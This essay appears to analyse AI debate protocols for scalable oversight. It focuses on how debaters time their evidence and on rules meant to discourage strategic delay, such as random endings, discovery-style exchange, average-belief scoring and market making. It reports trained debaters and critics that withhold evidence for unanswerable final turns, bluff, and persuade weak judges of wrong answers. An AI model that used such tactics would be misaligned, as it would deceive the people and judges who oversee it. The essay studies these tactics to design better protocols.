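Bob needs to understand only how Alice's argument fits together, not which of her answers are false, so he can follow the same procedure whatever she does. This is the main improvement on the prover-estimator protocol, where Bob's best strategy may depend on Alice's. Both sides have a dominant strategy, one that works whatever the opponent does. If Alice's claim is true and she can break it down stably, she wins every debate by answering honestly. If her claim is false, Bob catches her with high probability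 over enough debates. The guarantee applies to each question separately, not just on average.

The protocol also deals with obfuscation. An argument with one hidden error among 1,000 necessary steps has a *ρ* of 1,000, so Bob can reject it without finding the error. But he would also reject a correct proof with 1,000 necessary steps. With the limit set at 4, he would even reject a true claim supported by 55 of 99 papers, unless Alice found a less sensitive argument for it. A higher limit admits more of these arguments but requires more debates to check them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use debate only for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

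The protocol requires Alice to give her answers early but lets her postpone her reasons. She has to state at the start whether paper 17 supports her claim, but she explains why only if Bob picks that paper. She gains nothing from this delay, because she can no longer change her answer and cannot choose which one she must defend.

### What the guarantees cover

The proofs for the doubly-efficient and sensitivity-based protocols cover every strategy a dishonest debater could use, including holding back an argument until a particular round. This is possible partly because the rules leave little room for this tactic. The outcome depends on one small check. The debaters make no closing speeches, and the judge does not weigh two competing stories. As long as the check is sound, it makes no difference whether the judge tends to favour early or late evidence.

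As Holland and colleagues point out, a correct verdict still leaves the order of disclosure partly free.

All three protocols assume that every sub-claim has a definite answer, but ambiguous claims caused problems in the physics debates. "This paper supports the claim" could mean that the paper's data support it or that its authors do, and Alice could switch between the two just as the iceberg debater did. In practice, the debaters would have to agree on a definition first, or Bob would need to be able to cross-examine Alice about what she meant.

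The judge also has to be reliable on the step that decides the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for varying human opinions in the doubly-efficient protocol, but leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

In the doubly-efficient model, both debaters and the judge can consult the same source of judgment, which stands for human opinion and can also include search results or sensor readings. This is the model's most important assumption for delayed evidence, because it means neither debater has private evidence to hold in reserve.

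If Alice alone held a document, the doubly-efficient protocol could fail because Bob couldn't check the steps that relied on it. In the sensitivity-based protocol, Bob could still pick a sub-claim that depended on the document, but the judge would need a way to check it without taking Alice's word. Bob also has no way to introduce private evidence of his own. If he alone knew that paper 17 was fraudulent, he could only pick that paper and rely on the judge to discover the fraud.

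## Rules about turns and when the debate ends

The protocols with proofs decide a debate on one small check, so debaters gain little by speaking last. When the judge weighs a whole free-text exchange, speaking last helps more, and trained models may learn to exploit this. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a post by a former competitive debater, describes critics that Lennie Wells and colleagues trained through self-play, which withheld their most valuable criticism until the final turn. According to Kenton and colleagues, the critic in Wells's experiments exploited the judge through spurious critiques, so the criticism it withheld may often have been spurious too.

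Three changes to the rules could make the last turn less valuable: having both debaters speak at once, guaranteeing a reply, and making the end unpredictable.

### Simultaneous turns

Simultaneous turns remove the second speaker's advantage within a round. Barnes and colleagues used them in the physics debates partly for this reason. They had also seen one debater set the framework for a question so that the other could only attack it, so they had both sides first make their own case.

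A simpler fix is to choose the speaking order at random. Kovařík and Carey note that this makes the contest fair, but the last speaker can still make bolder claims than they could if their opponent had a chance to reply. They suggest comparing the results of both orders to test whether a debate is tracking the truth. In their model, the judge estimates a number and the debaters pull the estimate in opposite directions. If it ends at 0.6 when one debater speaks last and at 0.4 when the other does, at least one of those results must be wrong by 0.1 or more. A large gap therefore suggests that the debate is not tracking the truth. Simultaneous turns leave no order to compare, so a developer who uses them could still run some debates sequentially, in both orders, as a check.

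In 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between simultaneous and sequential turns. But they only prompted their debaters and did not train them, and the second speaker was as likely to defend the wrong answer as the right one, so any advantage from speaking second could largely cancel out in the average. Even when debaters write simultaneously, one speech has to come first on the page. The model judges often favoured one position, more so in debates than in other protocols. Kenton and colleagues concluded that randomising the positions was enough to deal with this bias.

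The final round remains a problem because neither side can answer what the other says there. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Bob's fragile sentence multiplies the odds for his answer by 4 if Alice cannot answer it and by 1.5 if she can. Alice has a robust fact that divides those odds by 3 whether or not Bob can answer it. If both save their evidence for a simultaneous final round, the judge ends with a probability of 0.57 for Bob's answer, and Bob wins. With time for replies, that probability would have been 0.33. The simultaneous ending favours the debater whose evidence is more fragile.

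Simultaneous turns also cost the second speaker a reply, because neither side can answer the other's last speech.

Barnes and colleagues made it harder for debaters to save a surprise for the end by closing each round with objections. Only the objections in the last round went unanswered, and they had to concern something the opponent had already said. A debater could still end with a false objection.

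### A guaranteed reply

A protocol could give the opponent another turn whenever a debater introduces new evidence. In a story debate, the software that verifies quotations could also check whether each one is new. If Bob in round four quotes the sentence about the unopened report for the first time, Alice gets an extra turn, quotes the breakfast scene, and lowers the judge's estimate from 0.8 to 0.6.

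Bob gets 0.6 whenever he shows the sentence, so he no longer gains by avoiding a reply, but he also loses nothing by waiting. He may still wait because the judge gives late evidence more weight, because a tool result is due, or because he wants to see how Alice uses her limited space.

#### How long the replies can go on

Alice's reply contains a new quotation, so Bob gets another turn. The debate ends when a turn contains no new evidence. This limits the number of turns, but the limit is high. At 250 characters of quotation per turn, two debaters would need about 111 turns to reveal an average story from Michael and colleagues' experiment.

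Arguments have no such limit, and software cannot reliably tell a new argument from an old one in different words. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes the extreme case, in which a dishonest debater can argue forever and a human judge therefore cannot tell an honest outcome from a dishonest one. Barnes and colleagues also worried that a dishonest debater might delay the debate or create confusion to force a draw.

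Letting either debater give up some reward for another round could discourage this. The debate researcher Ethan Elasky proposes this rule in a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*. If both debaters want another round, a random draw decides who gives up the reward. The rule is meant for debates that explore an argument one branch at a time, but the captain's story can illustrate it. Suppose each debater's reward is the judge's final belief in that debater's answer, and the debater who gives up reward for a round loses 0.05. After Bob's late sentence, Alice would receive 0.2. A reply would raise this to 0.4, or 0.35 after the deduction, so she requests another round.

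If a reply would gain Bob's opponent only 0.03, she stays silent, and his slightly fragile evidence goes unchallenged. Michael and colleagues had another reason not to penalize debaters for length. A debater who expected to lose could reduce the penalty by losing faster, for instance by making a worse argument.

#### Who gets the last word

A guaranteed reply also gives the last word to whoever makes it. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, a rebuttal protected the weakened judge from the critic's bluffs, but the solver used its unanswered turn for aggressive rhetoric. The weakened judge's verdicts still became less reliable during training. Their reliability started lower than that of the normal judge's verdicts in debates without a rebuttal, and it fell about as fast.

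Each extra turn also gives a debater more room to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less space to explain subtle errors. Guaranteeing a reply would involve the same trade-off.

Arcadia Alignment tested rebuttals in 2026 without training the debaters. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers then favoured the solutions that did best with a weaker judge, much as training would. Adding a rebuttal made the favoured solutions more accurate on programming problems and visual puzzles. On mathematical proofs written in Lean, the rebuttal made the favoured solutions less accurate, yet the solver won more often, so having the last word seems to have helped the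 solver persuade the judge of wrong answers. The main analysis covered only 28 questions.

This method needed about 52,500 calls to the debating model per question, at a cost of roughly $500, and the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of turns. In an ordinary debate, a reply takes only one more call, but it is useful only if it changes the judge's mind when it should. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that their judge used second speeches, and Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals rarely changed a verdict. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the Elasky experiment, cautions that rebuttals might still be valuable in training.

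In American competitive policy debate, the affirmative side, which has to prove its case, speaks first and last. To make this possible, the speaking order flips halfway through, so the negative side gives two speeches in a row. In the high-school version, those two speeches total thirteen minutes, and the next affirmative speaker has five minutes to answer them. Flipping the order gives the affirmative side the last word but does not stop it from saving evidence for its final speech.

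### An ending that debaters cannot foresee

Michael and colleagues recommend debates of unbounded length, so that debaters always argue as if the opponent may have another turn. One way to do this is to have the software randomly end or continue the debate after each round.

Suppose Bob speaks last in each round, has one fact to show, and receives the judge's final belief in his answer as his reward. The judge is naive. Let

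- *u* be the judge's belief if Bob never shows the fact,
- *v* the belief if he shows it and Alice has no chance to answer,
- *w* the belief after Alice answers it, and
- *c* the chance of another round.

If Bob shows the fact now, the debate ends at once with probability 1 − *c* and he gets *v*. Otherwise Alice answers and he gets *w*. His average reward is

(1 − *c*)*v* + *cw*.

If he waits one round, the debate may end before he has shown anything, which leaves him with *u*. If it continues, he is in the same position as before. His average reward is

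(1 − *c*)*u* + *c*[(1 − *c*)*v* + *cw*].

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives (1 − *c*)[(1 − *c*)*v* + *cw* − *u*]. Bob therefore does better by showing the fact now whenever

(1 − *c*)*v* + *cw* > *u*.

In the captain's story, *u* is 0.5, *v* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.6. With *c* at 0.75, showing the sentence now gives Bob an average of 0.65, and waiting one round gives him about 0.61. Each further round of waiting moves his average closer to 0.5. Bob faces the same choice in every round, so he either shows the fact at the first opportunity or never does.

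#### When the fact stays hidden

Bob never shows the fact if Alice's answer is damaging enough. If her answer would bring the judge down to 0.3, showing the fact yields an average of only 0.425, so Bob does better by staying at 0.5. If the final turn were known, he would wait until then to show the fact and end at 0.8, but the random ending leads him to withhold it altogether.

The judge may still be better off. If Alice's answer is fair, the full exchange supports a belief of 0.3, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0.8. But if her answer is persuasive and misleading, an honest Bob hides sound evidence. When both debaters have read the same story, Alice can quote the damaging fact herself and answer it, but evidence that only Bob holds stays hidden.

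The choice of *c* involves a trade-off between length and scrutiny. The table keeps *u* at 0.5 and *v* at 0.8.

| Chance *c* of another round | Average number of rounds | Chance that the debate ends before Alice can answer | Bob shows the fact only if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 25% | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5% | 0.48 |

A short random debate brings out more facts but often ends before anyone can test them. A long one leaves few facts unanswered, but the judge has to read much more.

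#### Minimum and maximum lengths

A developer may want to guarantee a few rounds, since the judge may learn very little from a debate that stops after one, but this brings back some delay. If the first three rounds are guaranteed, Alice can always answer a fact that Bob shows in round one, so he gets 0.6 for showing it then. He gets 0.65 on average if he waits until round three, the first round that might be the last.

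A known maximum number of rounds has a similar effect. With *c* at 0.75 and a limit of three rounds, Bob does slightly better by waiting from the start to show the fact (0.67 against 0.65), because he may reach a final turn that Alice cannot answer. With a limit of four rounds, he shows the fact immediately.

The result therefore depends on a constant chance of stopping, and uncertainty about when the debate ends is not enough by itself. In Gratton and colleagues' model, senders of fake scandals also delay even when the deadline is random.

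An unpredictable ending also leaves other motives for withholding evidence. A debater who expects a favourable tool result may accept the risk of waiting for it. A debater who is already ahead and is rewarded only for winning has no reason to disclose any evidence.

### When the judge decides to stop

If the judge decides when to end the debate, as in Michael and colleagues' experiment, debaters can predict and influence that decision, especially when they can see the judge's probabilities.

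If the judge stops the debate on reaching 0.8, Bob should show the sentence about the unopened report in round one. That sentence moves the judge from 0.5 to 0.8, which ends the debate before Alice can answer. Bob's evidence goes unexamined even though he disclosed it immediately, just as it would if he had saved it for a known final turn.

If the judge waits for a probability of 0.9 before ending the debate, Bob has a reason to delay showing the sentence. It multiplies the odds by 4, so it can end the debate only if the judge is already at about 0.69. Bob should first use other arguments to bring the judge to that point, then show the sentence.

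A careful judge would continue more often. Michael and colleagues scored their judges on the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave the correct answer, and subtracted 0.05 bits for each extra round. A well-calibrated judge should therefore continue whenever another round is likely to provide more than 0.05 bits of information. Human debates provided 0.09 bits per round on average. At a belief of 0.8, the judge still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so an answer from Alice could easily provide more than the 0.05 bits lost by continuing. But the judges were overconfident when they gave probabilities above 90%, and an overconfident judge underestimates how much another round could reveal.

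Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first round and after any change in the judge's preferred answer. In a third of the misjudged debates, judges had stopped too early at one of these points. The rule would give Alice a reply if Bob's sentence changed which answer the judge preferred, but not if it raised the judge's belief in Bob's answer from 0.69 to 0.9, because the judge already preferred that answer. Requiring another round after any large change in belief would give her a reply in that case too, but it would make debates longer.

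Hiding the judge's probabilities would make the ending harder to predict, but debaters also use them to learn what the judge still doubts. If the ending is fully random, the judge can't stop once the question seems settled, so the debate may continue past that point or end while the question is still open.

Debaters can also control when a debate ends. The physics debates stopped early if neither side challenged the other's objections. Barnes and colleagues told judges to treat conceded objections as probably valid. They were fairly sure this instruction was a mistake. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection that would succeed more than 10% of the time. The honest debater should challenge it only if that gives a better chance of winning than conceding. A debater may therefore concede a bad objection because the rest of the case is strong enough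 to win anyway.

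## Rules about new evidence, advance exchange and scoring

A guaranteed reply or a random ending changes what Bob can expect after he shows a fact. Courts and debating competitions also regulate evidence directly, by limiting when a side may introduce it or by making the sides show it to each other beforehand. An AI protocol can use both kinds of rule, and its developer can also choose how to reward the debaters for each round.

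### Bans on new material

In American policy debate, each of the four debaters gives a constructive speech and later a shorter rebuttal. The sides introduce their arguments in the constructive speeches and defend them in the rebuttals. The affirmative side gives the last rebuttal, so the negative side cannot answer anything new in it.

In *Giving Better 1AR's*, his advice on the first affirmative rebuttal (1AR), Cheshier writes that judges expect to screen out new claims and revived claims that the side had dropped earlier when they hear the last affirmative speech. The 1AR therefore has to maintain every argument that the last speaker may need.

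This convention seems to restrict arguments more than evidence. Cheshier advises against reading much new evidence in the first rebuttal, mainly because time is so short. He also suggests steering the debate towards issues on which the team has a lot more evidence that it can read in its last speech if necessary. A team that does this keeps evidence in reserve for a speech that nobody can answer, though it has made the underlying argument earlier.

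Debaters can also get around the ban by being vague. If the first rebuttal is hard to follow, the last speaker can reinterpret it to include a new argument, and the negative speaker has little time to pursue unclear claims. Cheshier thinks this trick usually fails because judges notice that the argument is new.

#### Moving the deadline

In an AI debate about a story, the software that verifies quotations could reject any new quotation after a set point. Suppose it rejects them throughout round four of the debate about the captain's story. Alice speaks first in each round and Bob second. Bob quotes the sentence about the unopened report in round three. Alice needs the breakfast scene to answer it, but she has not quoted that scene before, so the software rejects her reply in round four. The judge stays at 0.8, and the ban has only moved Bob's best time to introduce his quotation from round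 four to round three.

If the ban covers only Bob's final turn, Alice can quote the breakfast scene and bring the judge down to 0.6. But she then has the last chance to introduce new evidence, and she can save a fragile fact of her own for that turn. Bob can still argue against it, but only with quotations already in the transcript. Wherever the deadline falls, one debater can introduce evidence just before it that the other cannot answer with new evidence.

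#### New evidence and responsive evidence

A ban on new evidence can also protect a lie. If Alice claims in round four that the captain read every report on the day it arrived, Bob may need a new quotation to prove her wrong. The rule therefore needs an exception for responsive evidence, meaning evidence that answers something the opponent has just introduced.

US federal courts make this kind of distinction for expert witnesses. A side normally has to disclose its expert evidence at least 90 days before trial. It gets 30 days after the other side's disclosure to add evidence intended "solely to contradict or rebut" what the other side's experts will say on the same subject.

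The word "solely" matters because the sentence about the unopened report does more than contradict Alice's claim. It also supported Bob's answer from the start, so he should have shown it in round one. A strict rule would exclude the sentence and let Alice's false claim stand. A looser rule would admit it, but would also let Bob hold it back until Alice said something it appeared to answer.

Software can check whether a quotation is new, but a person or another model would have to decide whether it is responsive, and the debaters would have a reason to mislead whoever decides. Alice would also need a chance to answer Bob's responsive evidence, which brings back the problem of how long the replies can go on.

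### Exchange before the hearing

In what lawyers call a "trial by ambush", one side produces evidence that the other had no chance to prepare for. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure of 1938 were partly meant to end this. They gave both sides in US federal civil cases broad rights of discovery, the process of obtaining information from the other side before trial.

The current rules also require each side to disclose some evidence without waiting for a request. Under Rule 26, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, the usual schedule is as follows:

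1. Within 14 days of a planning conference, each side names the people, and copies or describes the documents, that it may use to support its case. It cannot refuse because its own investigation is unfinished or because the other side has disclosed nothing.
2. At least 90 days before trial, it identifies its expert witnesses. Experts hired for the case must also provide a report containing all their opinions and the reasons for them.
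3. At least 30 days before trial, it lists its witnesses and exhibits, separating those it expects to use from those it may use "if the need arises".

A side that learns its earlier disclosure was incomplete or wrong in an important way must correct it promptly, unless the other side already has the information.

Initial disclosure covers only evidence that a side may use in its own favour, so it addresses delay but not the withholding of damaging documents. The opponent generally has to request those through discovery.

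Rule 37 sets the penalties. A side generally cannot use evidence that it failed to disclose. The court may also make that side pay the expenses its failure caused, or tell the jury about the failure, which gives a juror who would otherwise take late evidence at face value a reason to ask why it was late. If a side destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the court may presume that the records were unfavourable to that side, the same inference that causes unraveling.

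#### When late evidence is harmless

The court can still admit late evidence if the failure to disclose it was substantially justified or harmless. The law firm Sidley, summarising a January 2024 Texas ruling, lists four factors courts use to decide whether a failure was harmless: how important the evidence is, how much it would prejudice the other side, whether a postponement would cure that prejudice, and why the party failed to disclose it.

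Postponing a trial is expensive, but giving an AI debater another turn usually costs little. A protocol could therefore admit most late evidence and let the opponent answer it, excluding it only when the debate has reached its length limit.

#### The exemption for impeachment

Initial disclosures and exhibit lists need not include evidence that a side will use solely for impeachment, which means attacking a witness's credibility. Suppose a claimant testifies that an injury prevents him from lifting anything, and the defendant has a video of him loading a van. Surprise helps to expose the false story, because if the claimant had seen the video beforehand, he could have said that he has good days and bad days.

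The exemption also lets one side surprise the other at trial. *The Impeachment Trap*, an article by the law firm Gideon Asen, discusses a hypothetical case in which a side asks for surveillance video, never receives it, and learns of impeachment evidence against its client in the middle of the trial. In a similar real case, the firm asked the court to exclude the surprise evidence and the judge refused.

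### What early disclosure has changed in court

Studies of early disclosure in US courts mostly measure cost, speed and settlement. Judicature (2016) compared cases in a federal pilot that required specific initial disclosures with cases outside the pilot. The parties filed at least one discovery motion, such as a request to force the other side to hand something over, in 12% of pilot cases and 21% of comparison cases. The two groups took about the same time, with medians of 275 and 286 days.

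A 2018 study by Cantone and Lee, listed on the Federal Judicial Center's *Pilot Projects* page, had a similar result. In employment cases where a pilot required a standard set of early disclosures, the parties filed fewer discovery motions than in comparable cases, but the cases did not end sooner.

Huang (2013), in *Trial by Preview*, studied the rule requiring parties to list their witnesses and exhibits before trial. Most federal districts adopted it within a few years of its introduction in 1993, but a handful opted out until the rulemakers imposed it on them in 2000. Trials decided by a judge then became rarer relative to jury trials in those districts, but not in comparison districts. The difference appeared in separate groups of districts centred on California and New England, but civil trials are now so rare that the samples were very small.

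Huang's explanation is that the parties learn more from evidence when they also know who will assess it. Before a trial without a jury, they can watch the judge react to the evidence and settle once the result looks clear. They can't see jurors' reactions before a jury trial, because the jurors haven't been chosen yet. Sharing evidence can also make settlement less likely, because each side may think the same new facts strengthen its own case.

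These findings provide little evidence about whether AI debate would produce better verdicts. Debaters with assigned sides cannot settle, so exchanging evidence has to help the judge in some other way. Debaters that have trained with the same judge model for a long time are also unusually good at predicting its responses. They could use an advance list to predict which exhibits will persuade the judge, and choose their claims accordingly.

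### Fitting the story to the evidence

The main argument against advance exchange is that a dishonest side can adapt its story to what it has seen. Suppose only Alice has the breakfast scene. Without an exchange, Bob might write that nobody had mentioned any problem with the hull, and Alice could prove him wrong. If he sees her exhibit first, he will write that the captain had heard about a noise but had no reason to suspect a crack. The judge has then lost an easy way to catch him, even though he is no more honest than before.

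This matters less when both debaters have read the same story, because Bob already knows about the breakfast scene. He learns from the exchange only that Alice has noticed the scene and may use it.

A protocol can reduce the problem by making the debaters state their claims before they see each other's evidence. Rule 26 similarly lets a court order both sides to file documents simultaneously in sealed envelopes, which the court opens later. In an AI debate, the software could withhold the debaters' opening claims and exhibits until both sides have submitted theirs. Alice could also cross-examine a copy of Bob saved before the exchange.

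A commenter on the post by Barnes and Christiano suggested going further and having the debaters exchange their complete arguments, then quote from each other's during the debate. Like the doubly-efficient protocol, this works only if the argument is short enough to write out. In complexity theory, that restriction limits debate to roughly MA instead of PSPACE. MA is the class of problems for which a randomised verifier can check a written proof of manageable length.

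### A register of exhibits for AI debaters

An AI debate protocol could use an exhibit list like those used in trials. Before round one, each debater would register the quotations or test results it might use. The software would then reject any unregistered evidence unless it responded to something the other debater had presented.

The register needs a size limit, or a debater could list the whole story. With 250 characters of quotation per turn, a debater can quote 1,000 characters in four rounds. A register limit of 2,000 characters would leave debaters some choice of what to quote while restricting each side to about 7% of an average story from Michael and colleagues' experiment.

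The register's effect also depends on who can read it. If only Alice sees that Bob has registered the sentence about the unopened report, she can answer it before he uses it, but she may not have room to answer everything on his list. If the judge also reads both lists at the start, Bob can no longer surprise anyone by quoting the sentence in round four, but the judge has up to 4,000 characters of evidence to read before hearing any argument about it.

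#### Proving what a debater knew

A rule against delay has to distinguish a debater that held evidence back from one that had only just found it. The protocol can keep a log with verifiable timestamps for documents that a debater finds with a search tool. But if the debater had the whole story from the start, a log cannot show whether it noticed a particular sentence.

Courts partly address this by requiring the lawyer who signs a disclosure to certify that it is complete and correct to the best of their knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry". A debate protocol could similarly compare what a debater disclosed with what a competent debater would have found. It could give ten fresh copies of the model the same story and side, and have them list the most useful passages, with no reward for leaving any out. If nine of them list the sentence about the unopened report, Bob has little excuse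 for waiting until round four to produce it.

This test works less well for arguments, because copies may express the same idea in different words or reach it through different reasoning. Court rules don't offer much help, since Rule 26 protects a lawyer's mental impressions and legal theories from discovery.

#### Penalising the debater without hiding the evidence

Excluding late evidence penalizes the debater and also deprives the judge of information. If the software rejects Bob's sentence, the judge stays at 0.5, even if a full exchange would have supported 0.6.

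During training, a developer can separate the verdict from the reward. The judge reads the late sentence, Alice gets an extra turn to answer it, and the developer deducts something from Bob's reward for the delay. Alice's answer lowers the judge's belief to 0.6, the same as early disclosure would have produced, so even a small deduction makes Bob better off showing the sentence early. Courts can order payment of expenses, but they cannot separate reward from verdict so completely, because the verdict is most of what the parties care about.

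### Paying for belief in every round

A developer can also encourage early disclosure by rewarding debaters in every round, based on what the judge believes at that point. This doesn't require the developer to decide which evidence is new or who knew about it.

An obvious scheme is to pay Bob for each change in the judge's belief in his answer. Let *b*₀ be the judge's belief at the start and *b*₁ to *b*₄ the beliefs after each round. His total reward is

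(*b*₁ − *b*₀) + (*b*₂ − *b*₁) + (*b*₃ − *b*₂) + (*b*₄ − *b*₃) = *b*₄ − *b*₀.

The intermediate beliefs cancel out, so the total depends only on the final belief, and Bob has the same reason to wait as before. If he shows the sentence in round one, he gains 0.3 but loses 0.2 when Alice answers, whereas he keeps the full 0.3 if he waits until round four.

Paying him the average of the four beliefs does change his choice:

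| Round in which Bob shows the sentence | Belief after each round | Average belief | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.575 | 0.8 |

Bob gets one round at 0.8 no matter when he shows the sentence, but showing it earlier replaces rounds at 0.5 with rounds at 0.6. Average scoring therefore encourages a debater to show evidence early only if it still helps their side after the opponent answers. If Alice's answer would lower the judge's belief to 0.3, Bob would average 0.425 by showing the sentence in round one and 0.575 by saving it for round four.

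The final belief can count for only a small part of the reward, because Bob does better by waiting for round four if it makes up more than about 27% of his reward and the average makes up the rest.

#### Claims that impress at once

Average scoring rewards a debater for misleading the judge temporarily. Suppose Bob invents a striking claim in round one of a four-round debate, raising the judge's belief to 0.8, and Alice disproves it in round two. If the belief returns to 0.5 and stays there, he averages 0.575, compared with 0.5 if he had said nothing. The bluff lowers his score only if the belief drops below 0.4 and stays there after Alice disproves the claim.

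The developer could measure belief after Alice's replies in rounds two, three and four, and at the end of the debate. A bluff that Alice disproves immediately would earn nothing unless Bob saved it for his final turn. Disclosing the sentence early would average 0.6 and disclosing it late 0.575, so the incentive to disclose early would shrink from 0.075 to 0.025.

Average scoring also penalises answers that take time to explain. A careful argument might leave the judge at 0.5 for three rounds and then convince them in the fourth, while a simpler but misleading argument persuades them from the start. Training on the average would push debaters towards the simpler argument, even when the careful one would win the debate.

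Barnes and Christiano describe a related problem, in which a win-or-lose reward favors overconfidence. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater reports 98% and the dishonest one 99.99%. If whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano propose a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities instead. Under a base-2 logarithmic score, the honest debater averages −0.14 and the dishonest one −0.27, because the rule heavily penalizes near-certain claims that turn out to be wrong. This rule needs a reliable answer to score against, and the judge's belief halfway through a debate may not provide one.

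Scoring each round also requires the judge to state a belief after each round, and asking repeatedly can influence the later answers. With a model judge, the developer could give a fresh copy the transcript up to the end of each round, so that no copy sees an earlier verdict. None of the training experiments with AI debaters described so far used average scoring, so its effects on AI debaters are unknown.

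### Market making

Another scheme replaces the two debaters with a model that predicts the judge's final belief and a model that tries to change the prediction. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, describes it for a yes-or-no question:

1. The market maker predicts how probable the human judge will think "yes" is at the end of the process.
2. The trader writes an argument intended to move this prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
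3. The market maker reads the argument and makes a new prediction, and the two repeat these steps until the prediction settles.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

Training rewards the market maker for predicting the judge's final belief accurately, and the trader for how far each argument moves the prediction. The developer then discards the trader and uses the market maker to answer questions.

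Unlike average scoring, this method gives no lasting advantage to fragile evidence if the market maker predicts well. In the captain's story, a judge who had seen only the sentence about the unopened report would be at 0.8. A well-trained market maker would expect the breakfast scene to come up later and predict 0.6 straight away.

The timing problem returns if the trader plans several steps ahead. Hubinger notes that such a trader might release information "slowly in tiny bits" to earn more over time. Christiano concluded that a similar, earlier proposal by Katja Grace, to pay a liar for information that changes one's mind, was untenable for this reason. A trader rewarded for the size of each change in the prediction could also gain by misleading the market maker and then correcting the mistake. Moving the prediction from 0.5 to 0.8 and back to 0.6 changes it by a total of 0.5, while moving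 it directly to 0.6 changes it by only 0.1.

Hubinger proposes training a myopic trader, which cares only about its reward for the current step. It has no reason to save information for later, so it discloses everything that pushes the prediction in its chosen direction. He argues that this myopia should be easier to check than a debater's indifference to future debates, because an overseer would only need to detect whether the trader plans over several steps, not how far ahead it plans. The same approach could work in debate if training rewarded each speech only for the change in belief it caused. Bob would then show his sentence in round one, because he would ignore what Alice might do next.

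A commenter on Hubinger's post objects that the judge in market making must reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone, whereas a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,000 numbers and each argument can add only two. Debaters can repeatedly narrow their disagreement to half of the remaining list, so the judge needs to see only about ten steps. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust the trader's claim about half the list and would need about 1,000 steps.

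Tests of the idea remain limited. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes) uses a toy version to show that open-weight language models can play the roles, but does not train them or evaluate whether the method works. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts market making to groups of language-model agents and presents myopic trading as an intended advantage. Neither Holmes's demonstration nor Hubinger's proposal shows that training can make a capable model myopic enough to disclose everything at once.

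### Paying to continue

Elasky's suggestion that debaters give up some reward for another round has a precedent in the physics debates. Barnes and colleagues at first let the dishonest debater choose which disputed claim the next round would examine, as a deliberately cautious test. Picking one of the two debaters at random to make this choice created another problem, because the dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever it was picked, and the debate might never reach a claim that the judge could assess.

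Barnes and Christiano introduced recursion payments to prevent this. A debater must give up a small part of its score to choose the next claim, and the debate ends if neither debater will do so. An honest debater with a sound argument can keep giving up score until the debate reaches something the judge can check, while a debater arguing in circles keeps losing score without ever reaching that point.

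The payments can discourage debaters from holding back evidence, although they were not designed to do so. Suppose another round costs 0.05 and the debate ends unless Alice or Bob pays for one. If Bob shows the sentence immediately, Alice pays for a reply and he ends with 0.6. If he holds it back, he has to pay for a second round to use it, Alice then pays to answer it, and he ends with 0.55. If a second round were guaranteed, he could wait for free. The payment also discourages Alice from making small but useful corrections.

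### The rules compared

The table also includes the main rules from earlier sections.

| Rule | Motive for waiting that it weakens | Main cost or limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable timestamps | Presenting old evidence as new | Useful only when facts can change | Economic theory |
| Cross-examination | Choosing what a claim means after seeing the attack | Honest debaters may contradict themselves | Complexity theory and informal use in physics debates |
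| Guaranteed reply | Avoiding an answer | Longer debates, and the last word passes to the opponent | A rebuttal helped a weakened model judge |
| Random ending | Saving evidence for a known last turn | Some evidence never appears | Calculation |
| Ban on late evidence | Surprising the opponent at the end | Blocks some honest answers and creates an earlier deadline | Practice in competitive debate |
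| Advance exchange | Surprising an unprepared opponent | Dishonest debaters can adapt their stories | Fewer discovery motions in US courts, with no measure of accuracy |
| Average-belief scoring | Caring only about the final belief | Rewards claims that impress at once | Calculation |
| Market making | Saving fragile evidence for the end | Needs a myopic trader | Theory and a toy demonstration |
| Recursion payments | Prolonging the debate | Discourages small corrections | Design experience from human debates |
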